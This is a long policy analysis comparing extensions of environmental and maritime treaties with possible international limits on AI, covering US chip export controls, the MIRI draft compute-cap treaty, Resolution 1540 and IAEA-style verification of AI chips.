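Some scientists and companies want to add iron to the ocean to feed plankton, which take up carbon dioxide and may carry some of it to the deep sea when they die. The London Protocol of 1996 restricts the dumping of waste at sea. Its definition of dumping excludes material placed in the sea for a purpose other than disposal, unless this conflicts with the treaty's aims. Growing plankton is a purpose other than disposal, so it was unclear whether the treaty restricted adding iron.

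The parties began by interpreting the existing text. According to Columbia Law School's *International Governance of mCDR* (2025), they agreed in a 2008 resolution that ocean fertilisation fell within the treaty's scope and that anything beyond research should count as dumping. In 2013 they amended the Protocol to make the rule binding. The amendment requires governments to ban the activities listed in a new annex unless the annex allows permits for them. The annex lists only ocean fertilisation, which governments may permit for research after assessing the risks.

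This resembles the HFC case. Climate policy was creating a problem for the sea, as the ozone treaty had for the climate, and the parties had to decide whether their treaty covered it. The London parties agreed much faster, probably because hardly anyone was fertilising the ocean commercially and no large industry stood to lose.

Thirteen years later, the amendment is still not in force. According to the treaty record *Amendment to Article 6 of the Protocol*, two-thirds of the parties must accept a change to the main text, and the change then binds only those that have accepted it. With 55 parties as of October 2024, that means 37 acceptances. IMO's *Marine geoengineering* lists nine by 2025, eight from European countries and one from Australia. IMO reported that the parties drew up a work plan that year to get more.

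Meanwhile, companies have moved on to other methods. *Feeder Report 2026* (2026), from OSPAR, the commission that protects the north-east Atlantic, cites a count of 147 marine geoengineering projects worldwide. The number of start-ups trying to remove carbon at sea roughly doubled between 2015 and 2020 and again by 2025, to more than fifty. Most of the recent growth is in sinking seaweed and making seawater more alkaline. The 2013 amendment would not cover these methods until the parties added them to the annex. Some companies already sell carbon credits in advance.

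The amendment has had some effect anyway. Germany and the Netherlands have put versions of it into national law, and the parties repeated in 2023 that anything beyond research should wait. But OSPAR notes that many of the start-ups have their headquarters in North America, and the United States has never joined the London Protocol.

### Plastic waste under the Basel Convention

The Basel Convention of 1989 requires a country that exports hazardous or household waste to get the importing country's consent first. Most non-hazardous plastic waste could be exported without this consent. China, which had taken much of the world's plastic waste, banned most imports of it in 2018, and exporters sent more to Malaysia, Thailand and other South-East Asian countries. Many of the shipments were too dirty or mixed to recycle.

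Norway proposed moving such plastic into the categories that need consent, and the parties agreed in May 2019. Exporters can still ship clean, sorted plastic for recycling without that consent. The change took effect on 1 January 2021, less than twenty months after its adoption, because the parties only had to rewrite the treaty's annexes. Under Article 18, a change to an annex binds every party that does not formally opt out.

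Changing the main text took the Basel parties much longer. In 1995 they adopted a ban on exports of hazardous waste from rich countries to poorer ones, but it took effect only in December 2019. For years they could not agree how to count the required three-quarters of the parties, because membership had grown since 1995.

The parties to the London Convention and London Protocol have seen the same contrast between amending an annex and amending the treaty text. The figures for 2022 and for acceptances by 2024 come from their *Report of the Forty-Sixth Consultative Meeting* (2024).

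| Treaty and change | Part changed | Adopted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| London: allow CO2 storage under the seabed | Annex | 2006 | In force in 2007 |
| London: allow exports of CO2 for that storage | Main text | 2009 | 11 acceptances by October 2024 |
| London: restrict marine geoengineering | Main text | 2013 | 9 acceptances by 2025 |
| London: stop the dumping of sewage sludge | Annex | 2022 | In force in January 2023 for all but three parties |
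| Basel: ban hazardous exports to poorer countries | Main text | 1995 | In force in December 2019 |
| Basel: require consent for mixed or dirty plastic | Annex | 2019 | In force in January 2021 |

Governments may use annexes for easier questions, which would explain part of the difference. But that doesn't explain why the 2009 change has stalled, since several governments want to export CO2 and eight were applying the change provisionally by 2024. Many governments seem to give ratifying technical amendments a low priority. At the 2024 meeting, Germany called the low acceptance rate a weakness of the London Protocol and led an informal group on how to raise the rate.

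The Kigali Amendment took effect in just over two years, even though it changed the main text of the Montreal Protocol, because its negotiators had lowered the number of ratifications required. It needed only 20, while the ozone convention's default of two-thirds of the parties would have meant 132. Legal Planet's *Cutting HFCs under the Montreal Protocol* (2016) gave that default as the amendment's requirement.

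The plastic rules show that countries can extend a treaty quickly, but they do not address the whole problem. They have no effect on how much plastic countries make or throw away at home. The United States, a large exporter, is not a party to the treaty. Inspectors must also judge whether a bale of plastic is clean enough to ship without consent, which is harder than reading the label on a refrigerant cylinder.

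### Weapons of mass destruction at sea

After hijackers seized the cruise ship Achille Lauro in 1985, governments adopted a convention that requires its members to prosecute or extradite people who attack ships. In 2002 Spanish forces stopped a ship carrying North Korean missiles to Yemen but had to release it because they had no legal basis for keeping the cargo. The United States then pressed for new rules, and in October 2005 a conference at the International Maritime Organization extended the convention.

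The 2005 protocol makes it a crime to knowingly transport biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, or certain materials for making them, by sea. It also sets out how one country can ask another for permission to board a ship flying the other country's flag. A government can choose to agree in advance that four hours without a reply counts as permission.

The protocol needed only twelve ratifications and took effect in July 2010. But only about a third of the convention's more than 160 members have joined it. China and Russia have stayed out, and so has Iran, whose trade was one of the American government's main worries. India and Pakistan objected to a clause that favoured members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which neither country has joined.

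A low threshold therefore helped the protocol take effect but gave the remaining countries no reason to join. The United States got some of what it wanted by other means. In 2004 it began making boarding agreements with countries that register many ships, including Liberia and Panama. That same year, the UN Security Council ordered all states to outlaw trafficking in these weapons by terrorists and other private groups. The Council could bind every UN member at once, which no maritime treaty can do.

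### Nine conditions and six cases

Andersen and colleagues based their 2014 case for an HFC amendment on substitutes, suitable controls, experience with the same industries, reliable funding and a clear boundary with the climate regime. The other cases suggest four more conditions. To be useful, each condition needs a test that someone could apply before knowing the result:

- Link: the host treaty's rules helped cause the problem, or the problem does the kind of harm that the treaty exists to prevent.
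- Same people: the treaty's officials already deal with most of the companies that have to change.
- Suitable controls: the parties can use a type of rule they already know how to apply.
- Affordable alternatives: people can give up the activity, or replace it, at a bearable cost.
- Money: developing countries have a reliable source of help with their costs.
- Amendment rule: supporters can bring the change into force without waiting for most of the others to ratify.
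- Members: the countries responsible for most of the problem belong to the host treaty.
- Major powers: the largest of those countries agree to the change and apply it.
- Other regime: any regime that already covers the problem accepts the arrangement.

The scores below are judgements, and another reader could reasonably reverse some of them. The aviation scores are for CORSIA, and the shipping scores are for the proposed charge on ships' emissions.

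| Condition | HFCs | Aviation | Shipping | Marine geo-engineering | Plastic waste | Weapons at sea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Same people | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Partly |
| Suitable controls | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Affordable alternatives | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Money | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
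| Amendment rule | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Members | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Partly |
| Major powers | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Other regime | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | None involved | None involved |
| Result | In force, limits mostly met | In force, little effect | Not adopted | Not in force | In force for most countries | In force, few members |

HFCs and plastic waste are the two clearest successes, at least in getting rules into force for most of the countries that matter. Only these two cases fully had both affordable alternatives and a usable amendment rule. Airlines and shipowners have no cheap replacement for oil at the scale they need, so governments would not agree to a large cut even with a good amendment procedure. The London parties could have given up ocean fertilisation at almost no cost, but their amendment needed too many ratifications.

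The legal link between the treaty and the new problem mattered less than the long argument over HFCs would suggest. The link was closer for shipping than for HFCs, but this made little difference to the result. Consent from the regime that already covered the problem also did not distinguish the extensions that succeeded from those that didn't. But governments such as India might have kept refusing to negotiate without that consent, so it may be necessary but is far from sufficient.

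Many developing countries would not have accepted limits on HFCs without the Multilateral Fund. The Basel parties extended their treaty without a comparable fund, probably because the importing countries wanted the new rules and exporters carried most of the cost. Whether an extension needs a fund seems to depend on who has to pay for the new rules.

The major powers' consent is the least useful condition for predicting success, because a treaty change that every large country accepts and applies has mostly succeeded already. Consent also changes over time, as it did in China and India. Legal Planet called India, Pakistan and the Gulf states a "weird group" to be given the most time to cut HFCs, since they are neither the poorest countries nor the hottest. Its best explanation was that they were the most prepared to oppose the deal. Governments can sometimes win consent by offering easier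 terms, as long as those terms don't undo the purpose of the treaty change.

### How far six cases can be trusted

Nine yes-or-no conditions can combine in 512 ways, and six cases cover at most six of them, so several explanations fit equally well. For example, if we replace the table's amendment rule with "same people", the two conditions still separate HFCs and plastic waste from the rest. The amendment rule has better support than "same people" because the London and Basel parties each used two procedures within one treaty, with much the same members and officials, and got very different results.

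Restricting trade with non-members may also help an extension succeed, but this condition was identified only after seeing the results. The Basel Convention and the Kigali Amendment both restrict trade with countries outside them, which seems to give those countries a strong reason to join, whereas the maritime weapons protocol and CORSIA put little pressure on countries that stay out. The pattern may be partly a coincidence, because the HFC trade ban does not start until 2033 and the plastic rules bound existing Basel members by default.

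The cases are also a biased sample. All six reached a formal negotiation, and most ended in an adopted text. Ideas that governments dropped early leave fewer records. Nitrous oxide is one failure that is on record. It depletes ozone, but the Montreal Protocol's parties have still not controlled it. Most human emissions of it come from fertilised soil and manure. Ozone officials have little to do with farmers, limits on chemical production would be poorly suited to these emissions, and farmers cannot simply switch to another gas. The conditions would have led us to expect this failure, which is modest evidence in their favour.

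A more serious objection is that HFCs may have been easy to control under any treaty. A few companies made them, substitutes were on sale, and the industry had already switched gases at least twice. HFC emissions were also only about a hundred-thousandth of carbon dioxide emissions by volume, according to Legal Planet, so governments could cut them without changing the rest of the energy system.

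The Kyoto Protocol covered HFCs for almost two decades before Kigali, and their use kept growing fast. This is the closest thing to a test of whether the choice of treaty mattered, but the comparison is imperfect because substitutes improved over that time and Kyoto set no emission targets for developing countries. The choice probably mattered most in those countries, and much less in Europe, which had begun regulating HFCs well before Kigali.

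### The case for a new treaty

Extending a treaty doesn't always save time, though supporters usually argue that it does. In February 2009, the year of the first HFC proposal, governments decided to negotiate a new treaty on mercury. They adopted the Minamata Convention in October 2013, three years before Kigali, and it took effect in August 2017. The work took longer than those dates suggest, because governments had already considered the subject for several years. Even so, the mercury negotiators had a mandate written for a mercury treaty, so they avoided the kind of dispute over the right forum that delayed the HFC negotiators by six years.

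A new treaty can also cover more of a problem. The Minamata Convention has rules for mercury mining, trade, products, factory emissions and waste. If governments had divided mercury among existing treaties, each treaty would probably have covered only the part that suited its own controls. This happened with plastic. Governments extended the Basel Convention to plastic quickly because they covered only trade in waste and left out production, the hardest question. In 2022 they began negotiating a separate plastics treaty, partly to fill that gap. Talks in Busan in 2024 and Geneva in 2025 both ended without an agreed text, mainly because oil-producing countries opposed limits on production.

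The High Seas Treaty, which covers marine life outside national waters, shows that governments will still join a new agreement. They first discussed it in a UN working group in 2006 and adopted it only in 2023, but then ratified it quickly. It took effect in January 2026 and had 100 ratifications by September (Hutchins 2026, *100 countries in*). The London amendment on marine geoengineering, adopted ten years earlier, had nine. Extending an existing treaty does not always get governments' attention, because officials may treat the extension as a technical matter that can wait.

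Even the High Seas Treaty rests on the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Jupille and colleagues point out that governments never start from nothing. They expect governments to create new institutions mainly after a crisis or breakdown. The mercury and high-seas treaties followed neither, so governments may be more willing to create treaties than this theory suggests, at least on the environment.

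### Overloading the host

Extending a treaty can also harm its existing work. The new subject competes with the old ones for money and meeting time, and disputes over it can spread to them. Russia's objection to paying for HFC projects threatened a fund that was still paying to phase out HCFCs. At the IMO, the dispute over charging for emissions has taken up a lot of time in a committee that also deals with oil spills, sewage and other pollution from ships.

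A weak host treaty has less room for this. In 2024 the London parties were still trying to raise the low rate of regular reporting by governments, with help from a consultant who was repairing the online reporting system. A permit scheme for geoengineering would depend on those governments to report projects and check the results.

The officials and groups around a treaty also bring their own outlook. The same year, the London parties refused observer status "at this time" to SilverLining, which promotes research on climate interventions, and to an association of carbon-removal companies. They admitted Friends of the Earth and OceanCare, a marine conservation group. A treaty against dumping tends to attract people who want to protect the sea from new substances. Their outlook helps if the main danger is pollution, but it could make the parties slow to approve a method that turned out to be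 safe and useful.

The Montreal Protocol was unusually well placed to take on more work. Andersen and colleagues reported that by 2014 its parties had ended 98 per cent of the production and consumption of ozone-depleting substances. Its fund, panels and national offices would have had less to do as the HCFC phase-out neared its end, and phasing down HFCs gave them several more decades of work. The people who ran the ozone regime therefore had their own reasons to want the extension, which officials at a busier or less successful treaty might not share.

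## Could export controls carry international limits on AI?

The strictest cross-border rules on AI so far are export controls, which require companies to get a licence before selling certain goods, software or knowledge abroad. Governments already have control lists, licensing offices and customs checks, much as the ozone regime already had a fund and national offices when HFCs became a problem. But export controls only restrict what foreigners can buy. For an international limit on AI, exporting countries would also have to accept limits at home, as the members of the Montreal Protocol did.

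### Chips, compute, weights and uses

A limit could apply to AI chips, processors designed for the huge volumes of multiplication AI needs. It could also apply to compute, the computing power used to train or run a model, or to model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can copy and run the model. Governments could also ban specified uses, such as cyberattacks on power grids, whatever model the attackers used.

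Chips are the easiest AI input to count. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the lithography machines they require. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty with commentary, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that governments could monitor this supply chain fairly easily because it is so narrow. They think intelligence agencies could find a data centre with 100,000 advanced chips, and probably one with 10,000, from its size and electricity use, but that finding fewer than 100 chips might be quite difficult.

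Compute is harder to measure, because inspectors cannot examine a calculation after it has finished. They would have to estimate the compute used from the number of chips and how long the chips ran. Scher and colleagues use Nvidia's H100 chip as their unit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their top speed, they would take a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴.

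A compute limit would also weaken over time. Each year, better methods have cut the operations needed for a given level of ability to about a third, so after two years a developer could get the same result with about a ninth of the compute. HFC limits do not have this problem, since a tonne of HFC-134a emitted in 2036 will trap as much heat as a tonne emitted in 2026.

Model weights are a computer file, so a company can send them anywhere and a thief can copy them while the owner keeps the original. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations and had published the weights of many of them, putting those weights beyond the control of customs officers.

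The uses of AI are the hardest thing to trace. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an article on export controls, Kim (2024) gives the example of civilian drone software that recognises objects. A buyer could retrain it to recognise military targets, with much less data and computing power than the original training took. The use a buyer declares on a licence application may therefore reveal little about the risk.

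### Proposals for binding limits

The draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. Its researchers expect that superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at every mental task, would cause human extinction if companies built it with present methods. The United States and China would join first and govern the agreement together, each with a veto. Its main limits are:

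| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training a model with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Training a model with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Keeping a cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s | Only in monitored facilities |

By 2025, about 30 models, starting with GPT-4, had passed 10²⁵ operations, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026). The limit would therefore be less than a tenth of what leading developers were already using. People could keep using existing models, but the limit would be much closer to a ban on new ones than to Kigali's gradual phase-down. The draft also restricts research into more efficient training, because that research would otherwise undo the limit.

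The draft concentrates on training because, in August 2025, its authors did not think that running existing models would bring superintelligence much closer. That assumption is much weaker now that AI does a growing share of AI research. A cap on new training would do little to limit what companies can achieve by running the models they already have, and the authors acknowledge that this would be harder to check.

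In the version of *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* published in July, Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) still say that governments lack the political will for the proposal. An earlier draft with the same title also covered hardware that could be used to build AI above a "Danger Threshold".

Other proposals would ban a goal or a use without setting a numerical limit. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and the public strongly supports it. The UN Secretary-General wants a ban on weapons that kill without human supervision, and more than 120 countries have said they are willing to negotiate on such weapons, according to Nicolini's *Reassessing Non-Proliferation in the Age of Autonomous Systems*.

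MIRI suggests that the United States and China could begin by jointly promising not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would then warn each other of major training runs, and only later negotiate verifiable limits. A promise about uses would be easier to sign than a compute cap but much harder to verify.

### The Wassenaar Arrangement

The Wassenaar Arrangement would be the obvious candidate if governments wanted to attach AI limits to an existing export-control body. It covers conventional weapons and dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. According to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*, its founders agreed in 1995 to create it as a replacement for CoCom, a group of 17 governments. CoCom had coordinated Western controls on exports to communist countries during the Cold War, but Russia joined the Wassenaar Arrangement.

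The members agree by consensus on lists of goods to control. Each government puts the lists into its own law and decides for itself which sales to allow. The Arrangement is not a treaty and does not bind its members. Members cannot veto one another's exports or review them in advance, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes. China is not a member.

The dual-use list includes some powerful computers, electronics and chip-making equipment, and certain software for creating or controlling "intrusion software", which hackers use to get into computers. But it exempts software in the public domain, so a new entry for model weights would probably not cover weights that anyone can download. The US thresholds for AI chips come from American law, not from the list.

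Since 2022 the members have failed to adopt several major proposals for new items, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. Russia has obstructed some updates, and the other members have no procedure for expelling it. Russia stays partly to keep its veto, according to an analysis reported by the trade publication WorldECR (2024). But list changes can take a long time even when Russia doesn't object, according to SIPRI.

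Some Wassenaar members have therefore acted in smaller groups. In 2024 several began to apply their own controls on critical technologies, and that September the United States introduced a framework for coordinating such controls with chosen partners. CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* describes this as an early step towards a new regime, possibly without Russia. The Wassenaar Arrangement is still useful because its members' discussions of semiconductors and quantum computers have contributed to national and EU controls.

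A group without Russia could update its lists faster, but China would still be outside it. In the HFC negotiations, by contrast, China and India were members of the host treaty, and the other parties could offer them later deadlines and money. Members of an export-control group have little to offer China, since much of their recent work on chips has been deciding what to withhold from it.

### American controls since 2022

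In October 2022 the United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment to China. A year later it extended the equipment rules to 21 other countries under American arms embargoes, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*. The aim was to limit Chinese companies' ability to develop the most advanced AI for military and civilian use.

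In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips almost worldwide. The rule also added the first American control on model weights, which covered only closed weights, those that developers keep to themselves, from models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Companies were to start complying on 15 May, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), a briefing by the American law firm Morrison Foerster. The government formally removed the control on weights in November 2026 without having tested whether such a control could work.

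The United States has both tightened and loosened its controls on chip exports. In January 2026 the government began to consider each application for a licence to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China, instead of presuming that it would refuse. Sellers had to show that American customers had enough chips, have the chips tested in the United States, and check who would use them, including remotely (Baker McKenzie, *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities*, 2026).

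Then, on 19 November 2026, a much stricter rule on remote access took effect. Chinese companies had been renting American chips in other countries' data centres, so they could use the chips without importing them. Suppliers now need a licence to provide advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to give more than a set amount of computing power to companies from China or other countries under American arms embargoes. The rule applies worldwide. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

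The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H100 counts as 15,840 units, according to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *Article II*, which sets out the MIRI draft's definitions. The threshold is therefore:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,840 = about 758 H100s

Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions about speed, 758 H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 15 days and 10²⁵ in about five months. A Chinese company could therefore train a model well above the MIRI limit without reaching the American threshold. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centres count as one if their operators link them to share work. A company could still rent chips in separate data centres for separate projects.

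Exporters now also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Sales to companies headquartered in the US are exempt in those countries if the exporter reports them. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that a country that tolerates evasion could face import restrictions or tighter licensing.

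### Smuggling and its effect

American officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of passing Nvidia chips to China. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026 and returned less than two weeks later. According to PBS News, he told a Senate hearing on 3 December that he now believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips. Chips are easier to smuggle than refrigerant in one respect, because a small box can hold hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth. But unlike a tonne of gas, each chip can carry a serial number.

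Some Chinese companies may have obtained advanced Nvidia chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia, without smugglers or the required licences (Quartz, 2026). This possible loophole appeared after the US government stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule. In May 2026 officials issued guidance that a company headquartered in China needs a licence wherever it operates, and said this had been the law since 2023. Renting chips abroad was a separate route, and its legality is still disputed. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls some of the government's new claims about past arrangements "contestable".

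The controls have made compute scarcer for Chinese developers but have not kept those developers far behind. In 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that if American companies stopped, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The gap might have been smaller without the controls. Losing remote access to chips overseas could matter more. In November 2026, The Business Times cited unnamed sources who said the Chinese developer Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to Nvidia chips in overseas data centres.

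### What would make export controls more like Kigali?

Even if no chips were smuggled, export controls would still let American companies train models of any size. Companies in countries that the United States trusts can also buy chips without accepting any limit on what they train. The controls change which countries have the most powerful AI, and may slow some of them down, but they don't limit how powerful it becomes. Kigali, by contrast, limits its members' own HFCs as well as their trade with non-members.

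| | American chip controls | Kigali Amendment | Draft by Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on suppliers at home | None on training | Falling limits on production and consumption | Cap on training |
| Who can buy | Those the American government trusts or licenses | From 2033, countries that accept the HFC limits | Countries that accept the AI limits |
| Who can change the rules | The American government | The parties | The United States and China together, at first |

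To turn the American system into something like Kigali, the United States and its partners would have to accept a limit themselves and sell chips freely to any country that did the same. The second change may be almost as hard as the first, because China could then buy chips by accepting the limit, and American officials would have to give up the advantage that the controls are meant to protect.

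Article VI of the MIRI draft shows how such a trade rule might work. Members would normally approve chip sales to one another and refuse sales to outsiders. Chip-making machines would have stricter rules, and selling them even to another member would need the consent of every government on the executive council. This is meant to address the risk that a country could join, build its own chip factories and then leave. The council could also limit the world's yearly production of AI chips, much as the Montreal Protocol limits production of HFCs.

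The draft shares a weakness with Kigali, whose ban on HFC trade will not cover air conditioners that contain the gas. The draft would ban selling chips to outsiders, but it would not stop outsiders from renting chips located in member countries. Scher and colleagues consider this tolerable because inspectors would monitor those chips anyway, and they suggest that members could ban renting if necessary.

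Existing chips would need more attention than existing HFCs got. Kigali does not limit leaks of gas already in equipment, but a developer could use chips bought before a treaty to break it the day after it took effect. The draft therefore gives governments 120 days to register all their larger clusters and requires 14 days' notice before anyone moves a chip.

MIRI argues that such an agreement could work without every country joining, provided its members controlled advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access. That is plausible if China is a member. Without China, the threat to withhold chips will weaken as China's chip industry grows, and each new American restriction gives Chinese companies another reason to buy Chinese chips.

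The United States could take a smaller step through its export licences. It already makes some buyers check who uses their chips, and it could also require them to report large training runs or stay below a compute cap. This would limit AI in the countries that buy the chips. But unless American companies faced the same cap, buyers would probably see it as a way to protect those companies from competition.

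### Resolution 1540 as a model

Export-control groups cover only governments that choose to join, and their rules are usually not legally binding. The UN Security Council can bind every UN member, as it did in 2004 with Resolution 1540, which ordered all states to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists and other non-state actors. The Council adopted the resolution under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, so no government had to ratify it. Paragraph 3(d), reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), requires all states to control exports of related materials, including goods in transit, to check who will use them, and to punish violations.

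Each country carries out the resolution through its own laws, as the Stimson Center's *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540* explains, and reports to a committee of Council members. The committee's mandate runs until November 2032. The resolution invites richer countries to help those that lack the necessary laws, staff or money, but it has no fund like the Montreal Protocol's. It specifies no penalty for a government that does nothing.

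The resolution already covers a narrow range of AI. Its definition of related materials includes technology on international or national control lists that people could use to design or make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Kim notes, for example, that existing technology controls could cover software that detects faults in equipment for making controlled materials. But a powerful general-purpose model isn't one of these weapons, and the resolution doesn't limit training. Nicolini argues that weapons using AI also fall outside the resolution, and wants the Council either to amend it or to adopt a new one on emerging technologies.

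Kim doubts that the model would transfer well, partly because it is hard to define dangerous AI without also covering ordinary software. In 2020 the United States tried to control certain software for analysing satellite images and other geographical data, defined partly by its use of a deep convolutional neural network. American companies, including ride-hailing firms, objected that this merely described a common technique for recognising images. A chip threshold would avoid much of this difficulty, but Kim points out that a buyer can rent chips through the cloud without importing any.

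The other problem is that officials have to judge the buyer if they can't tell much about the danger from the software or its declared use. Governments mostly agree about well-known terrorist groups but not about one another's companies, so an exporter's refusal could look like hostility towards the buyer's country. Kim thinks this would shift the resolution's focus from non-state actors to states, which some governments feared when the Council debated it in 2004.

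The focus on non-state actors also creates a gap. The resolution defines them as people or organisations not acting under the lawful authority of any state. A company that trained a huge model with its government's permission would probably not count, and a government laboratory certainly wouldn't. A close copy of the resolution for AI would therefore oblige every country to keep chips from terrorists and unlicensed developers, but would place no limit on the leading companies.

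The Council could instead write a resolution that governs what states themselves do, since Chapter VII also allows this. But the United States and China can each veto its resolutions, so it could not limit either against its will. Other countries might also reject rules made this way. In 2004 the five permanent members discussed the American draft among themselves for months before opening the debate to others, according to Reaching Critical Will's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*. The Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* reports that governments disagree about whether the Council should have a role in governing AI at all.

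A resolution would make more sense after an agreement between the United States and China than in place of one. If the two countries had already accepted limits on themselves, the Council could immediately require every other country to control its chips, without the long wait for ratifications that has held up the London Protocol's amendment on geoengineering. The Council would still need a way to check compliance. The 1540 committee relies mainly on what governments tell it about their laws, which would not reveal how the chips in a particular data centre were being used.

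## Could the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect advanced AI?

Unlike the Resolution 1540 committee, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors to check what governments report. The agency has promoted civilian nuclear energy since 1957, and its inspectors check that governments do not use that energy to make weapons. People who want limits on AI often mention the IAEA for this reason, but nearly all of them mean a new agency like it. Hardly anyone has asked for a Kigali-style extension, which would give the IAEA itself responsibility for AI.

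### Proposals for an "IAEA for AI"

In *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that superintelligence would probably require "something like an IAEA". Their proposed authority would oversee every project above a set level of capability or compute. It could inspect systems, require audits and restrict how companies released their models. Afina and Lewis (2023) reported in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, also supported an agency of this kind, but they thought nuclear technology and AI were too different for the comparison to hold.

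The UN's advisory body on AI was more cautious. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), recommended a scientific panel and regular talks among governments. It treated an agency with powers to monitor and verify as a later option, in case the risks became more serious. Governments have since set up the panel and the talks. When governments met in Geneva in July 2026, Chesterman and Hall (2026) argued in *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action* that governments should start building the agency too.

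OpenAI has repeatedly raised versions of this idea. In May 2026 it supported a body led by the United States with China as a member, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026). OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* says such an organisation should be able to slow the development of the most advanced AI "when needed". Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) reports that in September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for compulsory testing and a possible international oversight body.

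Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, does not seem to want the agency to inspect AI. He said in RIA Novosti's *Grossi Opposes Global Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that AI was too complex for anyone to govern what was happening in Russia, China and the United States together. He preferred to work with the leading companies on minimum guarantees, as the IAEA does with Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company.

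### How nuclear safeguards work

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 requires countries without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material in peaceful use. Each government first declares to the IAEA what material it has and where, and describes the design of each facility, if possible before any material arrives.

Inspectors then check the accounts by weighing and sampling the material. If a plant started the year with 500 kg of plutonium, received 300 kg and shipped 250 kg, they should find 550 kg. Between visits, cameras record what happens in the building and seals show whether anyone has opened a container.

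Inspectors cannot account for every gram, so the IAEA sets a detection goal, the significant quantity. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines this as the approximate amount of material from which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". It is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. At a plant handling 800 kg of plutonium, a measurement error of 1 per cent equals one significant quantity.

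How long inspectors have to detect a problem depends on how close the material is to being usable in a bomb. The IAEA estimates that a country could turn plutonium metal into bomb parts in 7 to 10 days, but would need one to three months if the plutonium were still in used reactor fuel, and three to twelve months if it started with low-enriched uranium. Inspectors therefore visit some facilities much more often than others.

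The choice of quantity also affects the budget. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure. According to Moore's *The IAEA’s “Significant Quantity”* (2025), if the IAEA adopted that figure, its inspectors would have to visit about twice as often. Moore thinks this cost makes member governments reluctant to change the number.

Until the 1990s, inspectors concentrated on the material that governments had declared. They then discovered secret nuclear work in countries with full safeguards agreements, most famously Iraq. In 1997 the IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement under which a government reports more of its nuclear industry, including uranium mines, and gives inspectors access to more places.

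### Counting chips

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, went through 24 of the IAEA's tools and looked for an AI counterpart to each. The main steps compare roughly as follows:

| Step | Nuclear material | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Amount, form and location of material | Chips, servers and network equipment in each data centre |
| Accounting | Weighing and sampling, with some error | Counting serial numbers |
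| Seals and cameras | Show whether anyone has moved material | Show whether anyone has moved chips |
| Finding hidden sites | Satellite images, trade data, traces of material | Satellite images, power use, suppliers' records |
| Checking use | Forbidden use usually leaves material behind | Forbidden use may leave only computer files |

Chips would be easier to account for because they can be counted individually. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a 2025 catalogue of verification methods, suggests putting inspectors and cameras in chip factories and documenting every transfer from there to the data centre. But Krawec rates compulsory hardware inventories as having low feasibility for now, because no international body has the power to demand them. A public database of news, patents and shipping records would be much easier to create, since researchers could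 build it without anyone's permission. The IAEA updates a similar internal system twice a day.

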